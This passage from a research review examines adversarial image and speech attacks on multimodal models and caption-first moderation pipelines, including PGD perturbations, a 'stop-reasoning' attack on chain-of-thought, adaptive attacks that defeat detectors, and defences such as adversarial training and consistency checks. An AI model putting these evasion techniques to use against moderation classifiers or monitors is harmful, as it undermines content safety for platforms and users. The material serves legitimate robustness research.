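An attacker who posts that meme would target the skunk, and a correct answer about the grass behind it would not help the classifier. But a pipeline like Pro-Cap, which uses the answers to several questions about each meme, might force the attacker to make several of those answers wrong with one perturbation. That could be harder than changing one word. Cui and colleagues' attack doesn't test this, because it had only one target per picture.

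### Context and query decomposition

Cui and colleagues then had LLaVA write a general one-sentence description of every class, and added the description of the correct class to the question they asked each model about the picture. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 48.3% to 73.6% for LLaVA, from 28.6% to 87.5% for BLIP-2 and from 21.1% to 66.9% for InstructBLIP.

This defence is not fair, because choosing the right description requires knowing the right answer. The description may also reveal the answer. Under one of the attacks at 51/255, BLIP-2 scored 98.4% with the description added, slightly above its 97.7% on unaltered pictures. Cui and colleagues suspect that it was ignoring the altered picture and taking its answer from the description. If so, a description of the wrong class might have misled it just as easily.

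Their next method, query decomposition, doesn't require knowing the answer. For each possible class, the system asks a separate question, such as whether the picture contains a sheep, and includes the description of that class. It then picks the class for which the model is most confident. Cui and colleagues tested this with LLaVA on COCO and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

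| Photographs | Method | No attack | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | One open question | 87.5% | 48.3% |
| COCO | Query decomposition | 98.4% | 65.3% |
| ImageNet | One open question | 28.1% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet | Query decomposition | 90.6% | 58.5% |

Query decomposition had an easier task because it chose among only 20 classes for each photograph, always including the correct one, whereas the answer to the open question could match any class in the dataset. That probably explains much of the rise from 28.1% to 90.6% on unaltered ImageNet pictures. A short list also protects against attack, because the class that an altered picture most resembles may not be on it. Testing both methods with the same 20 candidates would show how much the separate questions contribute.

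A moderator's classifier has only two labels, so a short list of candidates can't help it. It would have to break the decision into questions about what the meme shows, an idea that some later test-time defences build on. An adaptive attacker would target those questions, but Cui and colleagues' attack did not.

### Attacks aimed at the reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this protects MiniGPT-4, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 against white-box attacks at 16/255. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA and from A-OKVQA, which requires common sense about a scene.

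One attack targeted only the final answer letter, and another targeted both the letter and the reasoning. The third, called the stop-reasoning attack, pushed the model to skip its reasoning and immediately give a wrong letter.

| Model and questions | No reasoning, answer attacked | Reasoning, answer attacked | Reasoning, both attacked | Stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 7B, A-OKVQA | 0.8% | 16.1% | 29.1% | 2.9% |
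| MiniGPT-4 7B, ScienceQA | 1.2% | 31.5% | 44.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 3.5% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 3.7% | 34.7% | 28.9% | 20.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, A-OKVQA | 0.7% | 36.2% | 21.9% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 1.1% | 57.0% | 49.3% | 22.4% |

*Accuracy under attack, on questions that the model answered correctly with reasoning before the attack*

Reasoning before answering raised LLaVA's score on ScienceQA from 1.1% to 57.0%, so Wang and colleagues seem to understate the benefit when they call it marginal. But the stop-reasoning attack removed more than half of that gain, and on A-OKVQA it left MiniGPT-4 only two points above its score without reasoning.

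The experiment also favoured reasoning in two ways. First, it used questions that the model could answer with reasoning. Without reasoning, OpenFlamingo got only about 35% of them right before any attack. This matters less for LLaVA, which got 92% of the A-OKVQA questions and 83% of the ScienceQA ones right without reasoning. Second, the attacks could stop before they had succeeded. To save time, they usually estimated the model's answer from text it had written up to ten steps earlier, and stopped as soon as that estimate was wrong. The model then wrote a new response, and if its answer was right, the attack counted as a failure and was not tried again. A more persistent attacker might do better, especially against long responses.

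Reasoning seems to help because the final answer depends on the text before it. In 84% to 100% of successful attacks on the answer, depending on the model, the reasoning changed too. In one example, the model mistook a panda's black eye patches for a monkey's sunglasses. Attacks that changed only unimportant words in the reasoning mostly failed.

The benefit nearly disappeared for simple object recognition. With 4 to 16 ImageNet classes to choose from, accuracy when the attack targeted the answer was 0% without reasoning and 1% to 4% with it. Judging a meme takes more reasoning than this, but it still depends on recognising the skunk.

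A meme classifier that writes its own captions could fail as these models do, by skipping the caption and giving a verdict directly. A caption-only pipeline can't skip the caption, so the attacker has to make it produce a misleading one.

### Describing the picture first

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to self-captioning, in which models picked a label for a photograph either at once or after writing a detailed description of it. The photographs came from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures altered by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard chatbot. FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA are versions of LLaVA trained to resist attacks, Delta2-LLaVA more heavily.

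| Model | Unaltered, label only | Unaltered, description first | Altered, label only | Altered, description first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

*Accuracy. The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000.*

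McDonald and colleagues conclude that having a model write more helps it resist attacks only if it is already somewhat robust. They base this on a strict significance test, which the ordinary LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points on altered pictures did not pass. The test used only 200 pictures, so that gain could still be real.

LLaVA's accuracy on altered pictures was 55% of its accuracy on unaltered ones when it gave only a label, and 54% when it described the picture first. For FARE-LLaVA, the figures were 91% and 92%. This suggests that describing the picture first made these models better at recognising objects in general, but they still lost about the same share of their accuracy to the attack.

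*Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) found that models that reason through intermediate image-editing steps were more accurate than standard models on both clean and disturbed pictures. However, their accuracy fell more steeply when the pictures were disturbed.

McDonald and colleagues also built a caption-only pipeline, in which the three LLaVA models described the altered photographs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a category from the description alone. The ordinary LLaVA described a photograph of an American coot, a water bird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore". Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude picked the right species from that description only when it used extended reasoning.

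When the descriptions came from the ordinary LLaVA, extended reasoning did not improve Claude's accuracy on the altered pictures. But Claude chose from a much longer list of labels than the LLaVA models did when they labelled the pictures themselves, so the experiment doesn't show which design was more robust.

### Newer reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length give mixed results. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a version of o1 that accepts images became more accurate on the Attack-Bard pictures when it used more computation for reasoning (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*). According to McDonald and colleagues, the gain was modest, and the attack's success rate fell from 46% to 39%. The model also improved on the unaltered pictures, and the perturbations had not been designed for o1. Zaremba and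 colleagues left stronger image attacks to future work.

McDonald and colleagues had InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model, write thousands of tokens about each picture. The writing helped significantly only after they had trained the model's vision encoder to resist attacks. One altered picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model's text mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model's text mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

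Reasoning barely improved the resistance of the most recent commercial models in these tests. Yuan and colleagues also tested FRA-Attack on the "thinking" versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Model | Standard | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 51.0% |

*Attack success rate*

They suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives before it starts to reason. The task was only to describe a picture, so reasoning might help more with a difficult judgement. But self-captioning is also a description task, and an attacker could control the thinking models' descriptions about as often as the standard models' descriptions.

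Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that long reasoning makes language models less robust when their intermediate steps are accessible. This is a reason for a moderation service to keep its captions and reasoning private.

In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) compared two robot controllers and found that the more robust one depended on the attack. They attacked the camera images of OpenVLA-OFT, which acts directly, and DeepThinkVLA, which first writes a plan. Both completed more than 90% of their tasks without an attack. Under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, OpenVLA-OFT completed 18.2% and DeepThinkVLA 49.8%. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, OpenVLA-OFT completed 83.5% and DeepThinkVLA 55.8%.

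The two controllers also differ in size, vision encoder and how they produce actions, so the written plan may not be the cause. When Trinh and colleagues switched off DeepThinkVLA's reasoning, they found no clear difference in its success under random noise. The same test under PGD would have been more informative, but they did not report it.

They also tried to detect attacks by checking whether the plan matched the action. The check was almost perfect against simple corruption, with an AUROC of 0.996, but an adaptive attack reduced the AUROC to 0.493, no better than guessing. A meme classifier's explanation, even a plausible one, may be equally poor evidence that its classification is sound.

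### Does the damage pass through the text?

A self-captioning model can fail because its text is wrong or because the altered picture still influences the final answer. To separate these causes, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, had Qwen2.5-VL-7B reason about the original and altered versions of each picture, with changes of up to 4/255. They then gave the model one version of the picture with the reasoning it had written about the other.

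| Question set | Original picture and reasoning | Original picture, reasoning from altered | Altered picture, reasoning from original | Altered picture and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 42.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 8.0% |
| MMVP | 72.7% | 31.3% | 40.0% | 9.3% |
| MMStar | 56.0% | 24.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |

*Accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B*

On MMStar, a set of general visual questions, most of the drop in score came from the reasoning text. Bad reasoning lowered the score by 32 points even when the model saw the original picture, while the altered picture lowered it by only 4 points when the reasoning was good. On V*, the text and the picture lowered the score equally. The model often failed to use an intact picture to correct bad text, much as GPT-4V followed false captions in the web-agent tests. In a real attack the picture would be altered too, so the model could not check the text against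 the original.

The swap may exaggerate the influence of a caption, because reasoning often states or strongly implies the answer, whereas a caption such as "a cat sitting in the grass" leaves the classification to the next stage.

Chen and colleagues also attacked three models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Their accuracy on V* fell from 70–73% to 0.3–6.3%, compared with 8.7% for Qwen itself under attack. Swapping or deleting their internal reasoning had little effect on most answers, so they were answering almost directly from the picture. The attack targeted the answer a model favours just before it starts to reason. Qwen might have lost its small advantage if the attack had also targeted its written reasoning.

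Starting with correct text does not protect a model from a strong attack if the model still receives the altered image. McDonald and colleagues began LLaVA's response with an accurate description of a baseball photograph, but their PGD attack at 16/255 still made the model continue with an insult and a refusal to answer. The same kind of opening made the attack harder on Delta2-LLaVA, the most heavily trained of the three versions.

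## Do speech pipelines and concept-based classifiers show the same pattern?

Researchers have tested speech pipelines and concept-based image classifiers against end-to-end systems, and a readable intermediate step does not consistently make a system more or less robust in either field. A speech pipeline transcribes a command and then interprets the transcript, instead of processing the sound directly. A concept-based classifier scores named attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and chooses the species from those scores instead of predicting it directly from pixels. Both comparisons resemble the one between caption-first and end-to-end image-text classifiers.

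### Speech in background noise

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared four end-to-end speech models with pipelines that transcribe speech using OpenAI's Whisper and pass the transcript to a language model. Three of the pipelines contained the same language model as one of the end-to-end systems, so that any difference would come from the transcription step. Most of the tasks were what Billa calls text-sufficient, which means that

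I(A; Y) − I(T; Y) ≈ 0

Here A is the audio, T is the transcript and Y is the correct label. The transcript keeps almost all the information the audio contains about the label.

Billa then added babble, the sound of several people talking at once. When the babble was as loud as the speaker (0 decibels), the strongest pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy on the text-sufficient tasks. The end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks, judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions. On sentiment, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash led the pipeline by 2.0 points in quiet and trailed it by 5.6 points at 0 decibels.

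The pipeline in this noise comparison used a different language model from those in the open end-to-end systems, so the comparison was not between matched pairs. That difference may have had little effect on the size of the losses. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) put four different language models behind the same transcriber, and at 0 decibels each kept 93% or 94% of the score it had with a perfect transcript.

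An earlier experiment had a different result. *LibriSQA* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested both designs on multiple-choice questions about audiobook recordings. The pipeline did better in light noise and the end-to-end model did better in heavy noise. In extreme noise both scored about 43%, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They probably did so because they could still use the wording of the questions and options.

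The quality of the transcriber could explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues used the smallest version of Whisper, which gets 7.6% of words wrong on clear audiobook recordings. Billa used a large version with about forty times as many parameters. A large Whisper model gets 2.7% of words wrong on the same recordings.

However, end-to-end models have also beaten pipelines that use large Whisper. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes in audio, with large Whisper followed by a text model of the same family and size as Qwen2.5-Omni. Both systems were trained on the same written commands.

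| Task | Pipeline, quiet | End-to-end, quiet | Pipeline, 0 dB | End-to-end, 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home commands | 98.3 | 99.3 | 60.2 | 65.8 |
| Smart-home function calls | 89.7 | 90.2 | 44.8 | 55.3 |
| Purpose of a request | 82.0 | 86.0 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| Details of a request | 59.8 | 65.1 | 20.7 | 22.4 |

*Results for the versions with 7 billion parameters, in babble noise. The last row gives F1 scores out of 100 and the others give accuracy in percent.*

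With 3 billion parameters, the pipeline was slightly better at function calls in quiet conditions and light noise, and the two designs were about equal at picking out details in heavy noise. Jung and Choi also found that Qwen2.5-Omni did better on Korean questions. Its lead in F1 grew from 3.7 points in quiet to 11.2 points when the noise was 10 decibels louder than the speech.

These two studies share authors and tested the same end-to-end model, Qwen2.5-Omni, so they don't independently confirm each other. Qwen2.5-Omni also did better than the pipelines in most of the tests without noise, whereas Billa's open end-to-end models did worse than the strongest pipeline even without noise. Differences in the quality of the end-to-end models may therefore explain part of the disagreement, and transcriber quality can't explain all of it.

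### One misheard word

The tasks also differ in how much depends on a single word. With babble at 0 decibels and the same large transcriber, Billa's pipeline lost at most 4.2 points, while Choi and colleagues' pipeline lost 38 points on smart-home commands. Billa's synthetic voices may have been easier to transcribe. A news story also contains many clues to its topic, while a command may have only two words. Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the language model treated this as a request to deactivate the feet. The end-to-end model interpreted the command correctly.

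Captions are probably closer to commands than to news stories, because one word, such as "skunk", may decide the label. Jung and Choi collected 1,206 transcripts that differed from the spoken question by a single Korean character. In one, the Qing dynasty became "the first dynasty". The language model gave exactly the right answer to 53% of the altered questions, compared with 73% of the full set of questions when the transcripts were perfect.

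Warning the language models that the question might contain transcription errors did not help. The two largest models' scores changed by less than one point, and the two smaller models' scores fell. A text classifier would probably have the same difficulty with a plausible wrong caption.

Transcribing the speech first helped when the transcript was correct. For example, Whisper accurately transcribed a noisy request for rap music and the pipeline passed "rap" along, while the end-to-end model selected rock.

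### Does an end-to-end model form its own transcript?

Billa found signs that some end-to-end speech models work much like pipelines internally. When the end-to-end model Ultravox and its matched pipeline both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In 81% of these shared errors the transcript was correct, so the error came from the language model.

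Billa also extracted the words that Ultravox's last layer favoured while it processed the audio, and gave them to a separate copy of Ultravox's language model. Only about a third of the words matched the true transcript. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the copy's agreement with Ultravox was still 0.94 on news topics, but 0.14 on sentiment, where a missing "not" can reverse the answer.

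In another test, Billa removed the parts of the models' internal features that predict text, and accuracy fell to almost 0% on every task. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Guessing would get about half of the sentiment questions right, so a score near 0% suggests the models had stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because the removal also damaged their ability to write.

Qwen2-Audio agreed with its matched pipeline much less than Ultravox did. If some end-to-end image classifiers also form an internal description, adding a written caption might change less than expected. But a captioner has to choose "cat" or "skunk", while internal features can represent both possibilities until the final decision.

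### Noise is not an attack

None of these four speech studies tested deliberate attacks, and as with images, coping with noise is poor evidence that a system can resist them. In Jung and Choi's test, noise 20 decibels quieter than the speech raised Whisper's character error rate only from 3.2% to 3.5%. Carlini and Wagner controlled the whole transcript with even quieter perturbations, although they attacked a different recogniser. The speech comparisons are therefore better evidence of how errors in the text affect the final answer than of which design is easier to attack.

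### Classifiers built on named concepts

Researchers have tested attacks on concept bottleneck models. These models have the same two stages as a caption-only pipeline, y = h(g(x)), but g returns a list of scores instead of a sentence. In a common version for birds, each score estimates whether one of 112 attributes is present, and h uses the scores to choose among 200 species. The scores vary smoothly with the pixels, so gradients can pass from the label back to the image and PGD works without adaptation.

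Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, write that the belief that interpretable models are harder to manipulate is common but has not been thoroughly tested. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) tested it directly in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, running PGD and two other white-box attacks on concept models and ordinary image classifiers. The concept models were more robust, especially when the researchers used sequential training, in which they trained the concept predictor g first and then fitted the label predictor h to its output.

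Rasheed and colleagues argue that concepts filter out irrelevant details and so make the label less sensitive to the pixels. They measure this sensitivity by the size of the gradient, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

∂y/∂x = ∂h/∂g · ∂g/∂x

However, the chain rule doesn't show that this product is smaller than the gradient of an ordinary classifier, which can be split into two stages in the same way. If the concept scores change sharply with the pixels, a concept model could be more sensitive than an ordinary classifier. The claim that concept models are more robust therefore depends on the experiments.

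Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, attacked the concepts while keeping the label the same. Small pixel changes erased 56% to 66% of the targeted bird attributes, depending on the training method. A second attack added about 30% as many false attributes as there were original ones and left nearly all the true ones in place. Sequential training was again the most robust against erasure, and training both stages together was the least. Caption-first pipelines usually combine separately trained models, so they are closer to the sequential version.

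These results don't contradict those of Rasheed and colleagues, who measured wrong labels rather than wrong concepts. But they are a problem for anyone who uses the intermediate step as an explanation. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a knee X-ray in which the model detects severe bone spurs that aren't there, while its overall grade for the disease stays the same. The text behind a verdict could mislead a moderator in a similar way.

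Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, measured how far the concept scores have to move before the label changes. If h simply adds up weighted scores, the smallest change that lets species t overtake the current species y has size

m / ‖wₜ − wᵧ‖

where m is the current lead of y over t, and wₜ and wᵧ are the lists of weights for the two species. For an ordinary concept model trained on 15 species, the average was 0.46. The abstract reports that a new training method raised it to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2 points of the original. But those figures come from different versions of the model. The version that reached about 4,250 lost 10.6 points of accuracy, and the one that lost only 2 points reached 14.3.

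The figure of 4,250 is also hard to interpret. The model has 312 concept scores, each between 0 and 1, so two sets of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. A model that gives different birds different labels must change its answer somewhere within that distance, so 4,250 can't be the smallest change in the scores themselves that would alter the label. The study has no end-to-end baseline, so it can't show whether the bottleneck made the classifier easier to fool.

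*Interpretable but Fragile?* compares a concept model with an ordinary classifier that uses the same underlying image network. The researchers altered the inputs of an image generator rather than changing pixels directly. They changed either the numbers from which the generator builds a picture or the named attributes that the picture should have. In an optimised attack, the concept model was more robust than the ordinary classifier to changes in the numbers but less robust to changes in the attributes.

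The paper describes this attack as a stress test rather than a direct comparison. Changing an attribute can change what the picture shows, so a new label might be correct. Random changes did not produce the same pattern. On birds, the concept model changed its label more often under both kinds of change, but only one difference was statistically significant.

### Correcting near misses

A fixed list of concepts allows the final stage to correct some errors. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, give the example of a no-entry sign with the attributes red, circle and slash. If an attack changes "red" to "blue", the result may match no known sign, but the no-entry sign could still be the closest. When any two classes differ in at least d attributes, their method allows for up to

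r = ⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

wrong attributes. If signs always differ in three attributes, for example, it can correct one error.

Hateful memes are a bad case for this method because a benign confounder may differ from the hateful meme in only one respect, such as showing roses instead of a skunk. Then d is 1 and r is 0, so the classifier can't correct any errors.

For the basic version of the model, without this error correction, Chen and Zhao also prove that the label probabilities shift by no more in total than the attribute probabilities do, so the final stage can't magnify an attack. The same limit applies to a captioner that samples its captions at random. If an attack moves 5% of the probability from captions about skunks to captions about cats, the probability of the label "harmless" can rise by at most 5 percentage points, whatever the text classifier does. This limit doesn't apply to a captioner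 that always picks the most likely word, because a tiny shift in probability can replace the whole caption.

### What carries over to captions

A stronger final stage rarely recovers what the first stage has lost, and this is the finding most likely to apply to captions. In the heaviest noise, Jung and Choi's four language models kept 63% to 71% of their scores, and the larger models did not consistently keep more than the smaller. A better text classifier may likewise do little for a caption-only pipeline if an attacker controls the captioner.

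Speech is easier than images for a pipeline because it already contains words. A good transcript can preserve nearly all of a spoken command, whereas a caption has to leave out most of a picture. But a model that has the original signal may not use it well. Billa's three open end-to-end models scored 30% to 44% at recognising emotions in dialogue from *Friends*, where tone of voice should help, while the pipeline scored 52% from the transcript alone.

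Results for concept models carry over less directly, because an attacker can change only the scores for the listed concepts. A captioner can write almost anything, including false prices and instructions, as LLaVA did in the web-agent attacks. A caption-first pipeline could limit this by asking the same yes-or-no questions about every meme and passing only the answers to the text classifier. That would stop an attacker from inserting new text through the captioner, but changing one answer might still be enough to fool the classifier.

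## Which defences help which design?

Training the vision encoder on attacked images is the best-supported defence, and it can help both designs because a captioner and an end-to-end model can use the same encoder. Other defences use text to detect an attack or correct the model's answer. They do very well against attackers who don't account for them, but when attackers did, either the defences did much worse or the attacks were too weak for the results to be convincing.

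### Hardening the vision encoder

Adversarial training attacks a model again and again while it learns. It looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ, t; θ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, in which PGD searches for the permitted perturbation δ that most raises the loss L for each training image x. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images, averaged over the training data (E). If the attack makes the model mistake the skunk for roses, the next adjustment makes it slightly more likely to recognise the altered picture as a skunk. Every adjustment requires a new attack, so with three attack steps the training takes roughly four times as long.

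Many researchers save time by training only the vision encoder. A widely used method, FARE, minimises

E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ; θ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

where φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder and φ is the copy in training. The copy learns to give an altered picture nearly the same features that CLIP gave the original. This needs no labels, and because the features stay close to CLIP's, developers can put the new encoder into an existing captioner or multimodal model without retraining the rest. LEAF, the method for hardening text encoders, applies the same idea to misspellings.

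*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* compares several encoders inside LLaVA. It scores captions with CIDEr, which measures their similarity to human-written captions and gives more weight to rare, informative words.

| Vision encoder | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack | Questions about text in pictures, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
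| Standard CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% |
| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 | 31.0% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 39.0% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 109.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 | 42.3% |

*CIDEr scores on COCO photographs, except in the last column, which gives accuracy*

Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA kept 62% of its caption score with FARE but only 11% with standard CLIP. The two AdvXLCLIP encoders did even better. Their developers trained them on attacked images from the start, using a huge web collection of captioned images, and did not require their features to match CLIP's. However, the rest of the model has to be trained to work with the new encoder.

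Even these encoders are far from fully robust. The stronger attack, which used several human captions per picture and retried pictures on which the first attempt had failed, cut both AdvXLCLIP scores by more than half.

A low caption score doesn't show that a label would change, so the study's targeted attacks are more relevant when an attacker wants a specific wrong caption, such as one that describes a skunk as roses. With standard CLIP, the attacker got the chosen caption almost every time. FARE gave partial protection at 4/255, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255. AdvXLCLIP-L largely prevented the attacks at both budgets, although this test used only 25 pictures with three target captions each.

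FARE lowered accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 42.9% to 31.0%, even without an attack. This loss would affect an end-to-end classifier that reads a meme's lettering through its vision encoder. A caption-first pipeline that reads the lettering with separate character-recognition software could use FARE to harden its captioner without reading the words less accurately.

The attack used in training also affects what the encoder learns to protect. In TeCoA, an older method, the attack pushes each picture away from its class name, such as "dog". Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, argue that this neglects everything else in the picture. Their attack pushes the picture away from both a detailed caption and its original features. Unaltered pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.313 to their captions. TeCoA's attack lowered this to 0.203, FARE's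 to 0.157 and the caption-guided attack to 0.091.

Waseda and colleagues trained CLIP on one set of photographs and tested it on 16 others. Its average accuracy on unaltered pictures was 51.6%, compared with 50.3% for FARE and 43.3% for TeCoA. Their encoder also had the highest average accuracy of the five methods compared under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, at 4/255. The captions are needed only during training, so either design could use the encoder. It might suit a captioner especially well, since captioners have to describe more than the main object, but they tested only classification.

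### Training the rest of the model

Once the encoder is robust, training the language model on attacked images helps a little more. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* did this with AdvXLCLIP-L. Under the stronger attack, the average caption score over two datasets rose from 41.6 to 43.5, and question-answering accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. On unaltered images, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%.

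The paper calls this end-to-end adversarial training, but in the best version only the language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder changed. Training the encoder further as well lowered the caption score under attack to 35.1, probably by disrupting what the encoder had learned from a much larger collection of pictures.

With standard CLIP, the same training lowered the caption score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack reduced both the caption score and the accuracy on questions to zero. The language model can't identify a skunk in a picture if the encoder's features no longer indicate one.

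This contradicts Rashid and Rivas's (2024) claim in *AI Safety in Practice* that training only the text decoder, which writes the caption, works nearly as well as training the whole captioner. They used BLEU to compare the captions with human ones.

| Training | Flickr8k | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures only | 0.232 | 0.281 |
| Attacked pictures only | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Both, whole captioner | 0.215 | 0.289 |
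| Both, text decoder only | 0.181 | 0.250 |
| Both, image encoder only | 0.050 | 0.092 |

*BLEU scores on test pictures*

The scores don't support the claim, because the only attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method. A model can withstand this attack and still fail against PGD, as one of the robot controllers tested by Trinh and colleagues did. Rashid and Rivas also don't make clear which of their scores come from attacked pictures. On COCO, the fully trained captioner scored slightly higher than the ordinary one without adversarial training. That would be surprising if the fully trained captioner's test pictures had been altered by 0.1, or about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

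Rashid and Rivas suggest that training only the encoder led to very low scores because the encoder's features changed during training and the frozen decoder couldn't adapt to them. FARE avoids this problem by keeping the new features close to the old ones.

One-step attacks may still be good enough for training. In the AdvXLCLIP tests, training with one step instead of three lowered the caption score under the stronger attack from 43.5 to 42.1. But the attack used for testing was much stronger than the one used in training.

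None of these studies trained a meme classifier. In an end-to-end classifier, the attack used during training could target the label itself. In a caption-only pipeline, developers could harden the captioner and then train the text classifier on captions of attacked memes. The classifier might learn to handle odd wording that way, but it couldn't learn whether a caption like "bunch of roses" matches the image, because it sees only the text.

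### Defences that leave the model unchanged

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, so many researchers look for defences that need no training. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that these defences protect CLIP better than hardened encoders do. On photographs of pets, accuracy under attack was 1.0% for standard CLIP, 31.1% for FARE, a hardened encoder, and 77.2% for COLA, a training-free defence that shifts a picture's features towards those of the class names. But the attack used only ten steps of PGD at 1/255, an eighth of the usual perturbation size, and Fu and Zhang don't say whether they adapted it to each defence.

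*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* found that adding random noise to attacked pictures before LLaVA processes them raised performance from near zero to about the level of hardened models. An attacked picture's features are unstable, and the noise moved them back towards those of the original, raising their similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence still worked when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies of the picture, but not against a fully white-box adaptive attacker.

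### Checking the picture against text

*Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2024) presents Multi-Shield, which uses CLIP to check an ordinary image classifier's prediction. CLIP compares the picture with a fixed sentence for each class, such as "Picture of a parrot", and picks the closest, without generating a caption. If CLIP and the classifier agree, the system returns their label, and otherwise it abstains.

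An adaptive attacker has to make both models choose the same wrong label. Villani and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Classifier | Unaltered: alone / with Multi-Shield | Attacked: alone | With Multi-Shield, attack ignores it | With Multi-Shield, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% / 92.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 20.4% |
| Hardened, CIFAR-10 | 88.7% / 87.0% | 66.8% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
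| Hardened, ImageNet | 75.1% / 67.1% | 27.0% | 89.4% | 32.5% |

*Accuracy, with abstentions counted as correct on attacked pictures but as errors on unaltered ones. The hardened classifiers are two of the nine tested.*

The 91.8% consists entirely of abstentions, so Multi-Shield detected the attack but did not recover any correct labels. It abstained on only 0.4% of pictures under the adaptive attack. It raised the nine hardened classifiers' accuracy under the adaptive attack by 1 to 7 points. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell by 7 to 8 points because the two models often disagreed even without an attack.

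A moderation service could send images on which Multi-Shield abstains to human reviewers, but Multi-Shield needs class names that describe something visible. Villani and colleagues warn that it may struggle with abstract labels, and "harmful" describes little of what a picture shows. A caption-first pipeline could instead compare two captions, as in the fresh-caption check for web agents.

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) detects attacks by using an image generator to make a picture from the caption and one or more image encoders to compare it with the original. If an attack makes the captioner describe a skunk as roses, the generator draws roses, and the low similarity between the two pictures reveals the attack. With BLIP as the captioner, the average similarity was 0.70 for unaltered pictures and 0.39 for attacked ones. On 1,000 pictures, the check caught 90.5% of the attacked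 ones and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the unaltered ones.

A moderation service could hardly accept so many false alarms. If 1% of a million posts contained an attack, the service would flag about 9,000 attacked posts and 95,000 unattacked ones. It would also have to generate a new picture for every post, which took 50 steps in these tests. Memes might cause even more false alarms, since a short caption rarely contains enough detail to recreate the meme.

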